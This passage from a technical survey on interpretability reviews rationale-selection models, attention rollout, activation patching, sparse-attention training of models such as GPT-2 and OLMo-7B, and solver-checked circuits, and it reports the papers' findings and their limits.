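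Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a real case much like the full-stop code. A selector of the original type kept only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance. They picked this example for effect, but they also tested how easily a classifier learns from meaningless selections. A classifier trained on random tenths of beer reviews reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. One trained on full reviews got only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first classifier did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. Even so, a selector that trains alongside such a classifier gets misleading feedback.

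To fix this, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a third network that selects words to make the classifier give the wrong answer. If the classifier treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The classifier then learns to give equal probabilities to both answers when given the attacker's selection, so it no longer treats the full stop as a sign of a positive review. They report better results than recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

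Rationales can also be incomplete. If "wonderful" alone gives a probability of 0.95, adding "funny" might raise it only to 0.97, so training on prediction error does little to make the selector include it. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore reward selections that produce a long vector inside the network, which they take as a sign that the network can use the input.

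Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, applied the design to pretrained transformers for text and images. They used straight-through Gumbel-softmax, lowered T from 5 to 0.1, and aimed to keep 10 per cent of the tokens in a film review or 15 per cent of the patches in an image. Small models had trouble learning to select and classify at the same time, so Dai and Goebel also trained them to imitate a larger model's selections and predictions, which significantly improved their accuracy. They describe the selected features as faithful because the classifier uses nothing else, but the selection could still be a code for the label. If the larger model's selections contained such a code, a small model could learn it too, and its accuracy would still improve.

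## Does sparse attention make a multi-layer transformer easier to trace?

Select-then-predict models remove words before classifying the text, but most transformers let information from every word spread from layer to layer. To find out which words reached the output, one has to follow the attention weights back through every layer. If each position attends to only three others in each of four layers, the output position draws on three positions in the layer below, those draw on up to nine, and up to 3⁴ = 81 paths lead back to the input words.

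The direct connections between layers also carry each position's own vector forward, so there are four options per layer and 4⁴ = 256 paths. With eight heads per layer, each choosing its own three positions, there are 25 options per layer and 390,625 paths. A reader can therefore learn little about which words contributed from a top-layer head's three nonzero weights, even though they look easy to read.

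### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed adding up all the paths. Their method, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the share of a position's new vector that comes from another position. It averages the weights over the heads in a layer and gives half of the total to the direct connection:

A = ½W + ½I

Here W is the table of attention weights, with one row per attending position, and I is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. The weight of a path is the product of the link weights along it. Multiplying the tables A for all the layers sums these products over every path.

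Suppose a network has two layers, with one attention head in each, and takes its answer from the position of "film" in the review "wonderful funny film". In the first layer, "funny" attends only to "wonderful", and each of the other two words attends to itself. In the second layer, "film" attends only to "funny".

| | wonderful | funny | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer's attention weights at "film" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
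| Rollout at "film" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

"Wonderful" has no attention weight in the top layer but gets a quarter of the rollout, because half of the final vector came from "funny" and half of the vector at "funny" came from "wonderful".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But it was already 0.69 for the first layer's raw weights, so most of the gain came from tracing attention back to positions that still represented single words. On a film-review task with a larger pretrained model, the correlations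 with gradient scores were 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout also did poorly in later tests on language models. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), it scored 0.147 on a precision-recall measure for question answering, barely above the 0.113 of a random ranking. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the whole network, scored 0.565. *Noiser* found an average faithfulness score of −0.03 for rollout across six language models, compared with 0.59 for a simple method that multiplies each input by its gradient.

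Rollout does poorly partly because it leaves out much of the network. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it ignores the value vectors, the rescaling of signals between layers, and the feed-forward layers. They treat it as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful explanation. They also prove a bound showing when rollout gives every position nearly the same profile of input shares. The bound uses a coefficient that measures the largest difference between any two profiles, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

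*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.0022 for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model. With a coefficient this small, the patches of an image would be almost interchangeable if rollout described the model fully. But the model's patch vectors are good enough for marking the outlines of objects, so the parts that rollout omits must keep them distinct.

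Sparse attention does make rollout more informative in one case. If no chain of nonzero weights links a word to the output position, the word's rollout is zero, and no information from its vector can have reached the output along such a chain. Softmax can rule out a word this way only where the network's design blocks attention. The guarantee holds only while the attention weights stay fixed, because replacing the word could change its scores and create a chain.

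### From ranking words to tracing a circuit

Rollout produces one number per input word. Researchers who trace a circuit want more detail than that. They want the set of internal connections that produces a behaviour. Take the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", which a language model should continue with "John". A ranking of the input words might put "John" first, but a circuit would have to show which heads use the fact that "Mary" has already appeared twice and which heads carry "John" to the end of the sentence.

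The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching, which swaps internal signals between two runs of the model. For example, one prompt describes demonstrations that lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", so the next two digits should be above 63. The corrupted prompt replaces 1363 with 1301. A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If this makes the model less likely to complete the year correctly, that head matters for the behaviour.

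A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is switched off or replaced, and necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that researchers rarely find a circuit that is small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. One reason is that networks often have several routes to the same answer.

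### SPARTAN: learning which objects affect each other

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, trained a transformer to use as few paths as possible. The network predicts how objects in a scene will move. Each pair of objects has a gate, which is either open or closed, and information passes between them only if it is open. The probability of an open gate is

1 / (1 + exp(−q·k))

where q·k is the product of one object's query and the other's key. A product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and −6 gives about 0.0025. Gumbel-softmax makes the random choice trainable.

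Even if the gate between two objects is closed in every layer, one can still affect the other through a third. The network therefore calculates a path matrix, much like rollout but with each open gate counted as 1. Each entry is the number of paths between two objects, and training penalises the sum of the entries.

In two simulated environments, the researchers knew which objects affected each other at each moment. They counted the differences between the learned links and the true ones.

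| Environment | Wrong or missing links, ordinary transformer | Wrong or missing links, SPARTAN | Prediction error, ordinary transformer | Prediction error, SPARTAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.37 | 1.51 | 8.83 | 8.60 |
| Physics simulation | 6.29 | 1.17 | 265.5 | 246.6 |

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner used the true answers to choose the ordinary transformer's cut-off for counting a weight as a link, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. The result is some of the strongest evidence that sparse attention can recover real dependencies. But the simulated scenes were already divided into objects, and the network received a separate vector for each, whereas words in a language model don't stay separate in this way.

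### Sparse post-training of language models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added the same kind of gate to language models that were already trained. Each gate multiplies a softmax weight by 1 (open) or 0 (closed). If only the gate for "wonderful" is open in the four-word film review, the weights change from (0.457, 0.307, 0.152, 0.084) to (0.457, 0, 0, 0). The weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head whose gates are all closed passes on nothing. Sparsemax can't produce all zeros because its weights always sum to one.

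Training minimises the expected number of open gates in all layers, subject to a limit on the model's loss at predicting the next token. In practice it works with the quantity

expected open gates + λ × (loss − target loss)

The program raises λ when the loss is above the target, which gives accurate prediction more weight, and lowers λ when the loss is below it, which gives the penalty on links more weight. The gates use straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so the later layers learn from discrete choices throughout training, unlike those of the Transformer Programs. Draye and colleagues also trained each sparse model to imitate the original model's predictions, which made training more stable.

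| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training passages (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The higher targets correspond to perplexity increases of about 2 and 4 per cent, so the models predict text almost as well as before. In a preliminary test on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, a third model, with 1 billion parameters, kept about 0.4 per cent of its links and found hidden items as often as its dense counterpart.

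For a 64-token text, a head has 2,080 possible links, since each token can attend to itself and to any earlier one. Sparsemax would keep at least 64 of them, or about 3 per cent, because it makes every token attend to at least one token. The sparse GPT-2 keeps about five on average, so most tokens attend to nothing in most heads. In the original GPT-2, many heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In the sparse version, this pattern almost disappears after the first few layers, probably because a head can close its gates when no token is relevant to it.

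A word with a closed gate can still affect the head's output because the softmax includes the word's score in its denominator. If the score of "film" rose from 0.1 to 2 with its gate still closed, the weight of "wonderful" would fall from 0.457 to 0.245, and so would the head's output. With sparsemax, a word has no such effect as long as its score stays below the threshold.

### How much smaller are the circuits?

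Draye and colleagues used activation patching to score every head and connection separately on each prompt. They then froze all but the highest-scoring ones and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to continue a repeated string of letters, this took 61 of the 144 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. In most of those nine, each token attended to one token a fixed distance back.

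They also tested the two models on choosing the right name, completing a later year and filling in a computer function's documentation, though they did not test every model on every task. The sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Because this test intervenes on the model, it is stronger evidence than a picture of the attention weights. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since the other attention components no longer respond to the prompt, but not whether the model would fail without the circuit. Scoring components one at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other. For each model, Draye and colleagues reported whichever way of freezing gave the smallest circuit, so the counts are probably low for both models.

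A case study shows what the smaller circuits look like. The prompt is *The opposite of "large" is*, followed by an opening quotation mark, and the answer is "small". To make the feed-forward layers readable, the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder. It approximates those layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "words for large size". An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the final answer.

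In the sparse GPT-2, five key-query pairs mediate 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small". Each pair belongs to a different head, and all five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. The original model needs more than forty heads to reach the same share. Draye and colleagues also traced the five heads' attention to features for "opposite" and "large", which shape the keys, and features for text in quotation marks, which shape the queries. Over ten such graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90 per cent of an effect, and the time to analyse a graph fell from hours to minutes.

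The 80 per cent figure was calculated, not measured by switching off the five pairs. The method holds the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed and adds up the effects along linear paths. It therefore leaves out any effect a word has by changing the attention weights, including through the softmax denominator. The transcoder is also an approximation, with a replacement score of 0.82 out of 1 on this prompt. A natural next test would be to patch the five pairs and check whether "small" loses its lead.

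### Does the sparse model work like the original?

The sparse model could give the same answers as the original by a different method. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 and found that they overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent on two tasks. For individual links, they compared each sparse head's open gates with the strongest attention weights in the same head of the original. These overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, versus 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads.

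So sparse post-training reorganises the computation as well as removing unimportant links. Draye and colleagues say that this reorganisation was the aim. A circuit from the sparse model can explain that model's answers, but it is weak evidence about how the original model reached the same ones. An auditor who wants to explain a deployed model with such a circuit would need its developer to deploy the sparse version.

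The effect of penalising links is easier to see in a toy problem, for which Draye and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer spread information about each digit over all the positions. In a sparse transformer, trained with a penalty of fixed strength, each digit of the answer attended first to the two digits it had to add, and then to the carried digit only when there was one.

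### Circuits that a solver can check

Patching tests a circuit on sample prompts. A solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to a precise claim, could in principle check every input in a defined set. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to build transformers whose circuits a solver can check.

Solvers work best with linear formulas and a limited number of cases, and sparsemax fits this description. In the film review, as long as "wonderful" and "funny" are the only words in the support, the weight of "wonderful" is

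½ × (score of "wonderful" − score of "funny" + 1)

which is linear in the scores. A different support gives a different linear formula. Four words have 15 possible supports, so 15 cases cover everything. Softmax has no such description because of its exponentials.

Tracing remains difficult because attention multiplies unknown quantities at two other points, and sparsemax changes neither. First, each score is a product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input. If a query entry is 2x and a key entry is 3y, the score contains 6xy, which isn't linear in x and y together. Second, the network multiplies the attention weights by the values, which also depend on the input. In a model as wide as GPT-2, with 768 numbers per position, these products made it impractical to check the extracted circuits directly.

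Somani could check circuits directly in a model with about 8,000 parameters. One task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the other was to choose the right closing bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The circuits had three and six connections, and the solver confirmed four properties:

- The circuit gives the correct answer on every input.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the answer.
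- Removing any one connection changes at least one answer.
- The answer survives any small disturbance to the circuit's final vector.

At the scale of GPT-2, finding an exact circuit was difficult even before any proof was attempted. Somani trained a model with sparsemax attention, which raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.197. Somani then selected circuits that worked on one set of prompts and, in each round, tested them on new prompts.

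| Prompts used to select the circuit | Quotation circuit, new prompts correct | Bracket circuit, new prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

Sparse attention weights did not guarantee a small circuit. The last bracket circuit was exact only because it contained all 144 heads. The two tasks need nearly the same method, so the difference must come from how the network happened to distribute the computation.

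Somani therefore removed the steps that rescale signals between layers and replaced the attention of two heads with short programs that choose a position from the tokens and their order. The choice is then fixed for any prompt, and no query-key product remains in the circuit. When Somani retrained the whole network, the network learned to give the right answers without the programs. In the final version, Somani trained only the parts that read from and write for the program heads.

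The resulting quotation circuit has three connections, which run from the input vectors to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to one program head, and from the head to the output. All four properties hold for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the full check took 67 seconds. Each connection is necessary within the circuit for 640 of the prompts.

Sparsemax played little part in this final check because a program had replaced it in the one head that mattered. The proof also covers a model that Somani built for the purpose, not the original trained network, and a counterexample exists outside the 1,280 prompts. The full model can usually find the answer without the two program heads. It still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both removed. Removing the whole circuit that Somani had first selected, which contained both heads, left only 710 right, not far above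 the 640 expected from guessing.

### What the links carry

Even a complete list of open links shows only where each head reads. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) calls this the readable half of attention. The other half is the content the head moves, which depends on the value vectors and is much harder to interpret. Feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, then transform that content at each position, and sparse attention does not change these layers. In the "large" and "small" example, the attention links alone would show that the last position read from "large", but learning anything about what it read there required the transcoder's features.

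Oskin's remedy restricts each entry of a value vector to between 0 and 1, so that it can act as a detector for some feature of the text. In models with 125 million parameters, between 44 and 62 per cent of these entries became clear and selective detectors, with little loss of accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run.

Another approach makes most of the network's parameters zero, in the feed-forward layers as well as in attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss. To test whether a circuit was necessary, the researchers removed its few parts and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance. But such models need much more computation to train, and Barez and colleagues say that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero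 parameters is still difficult.
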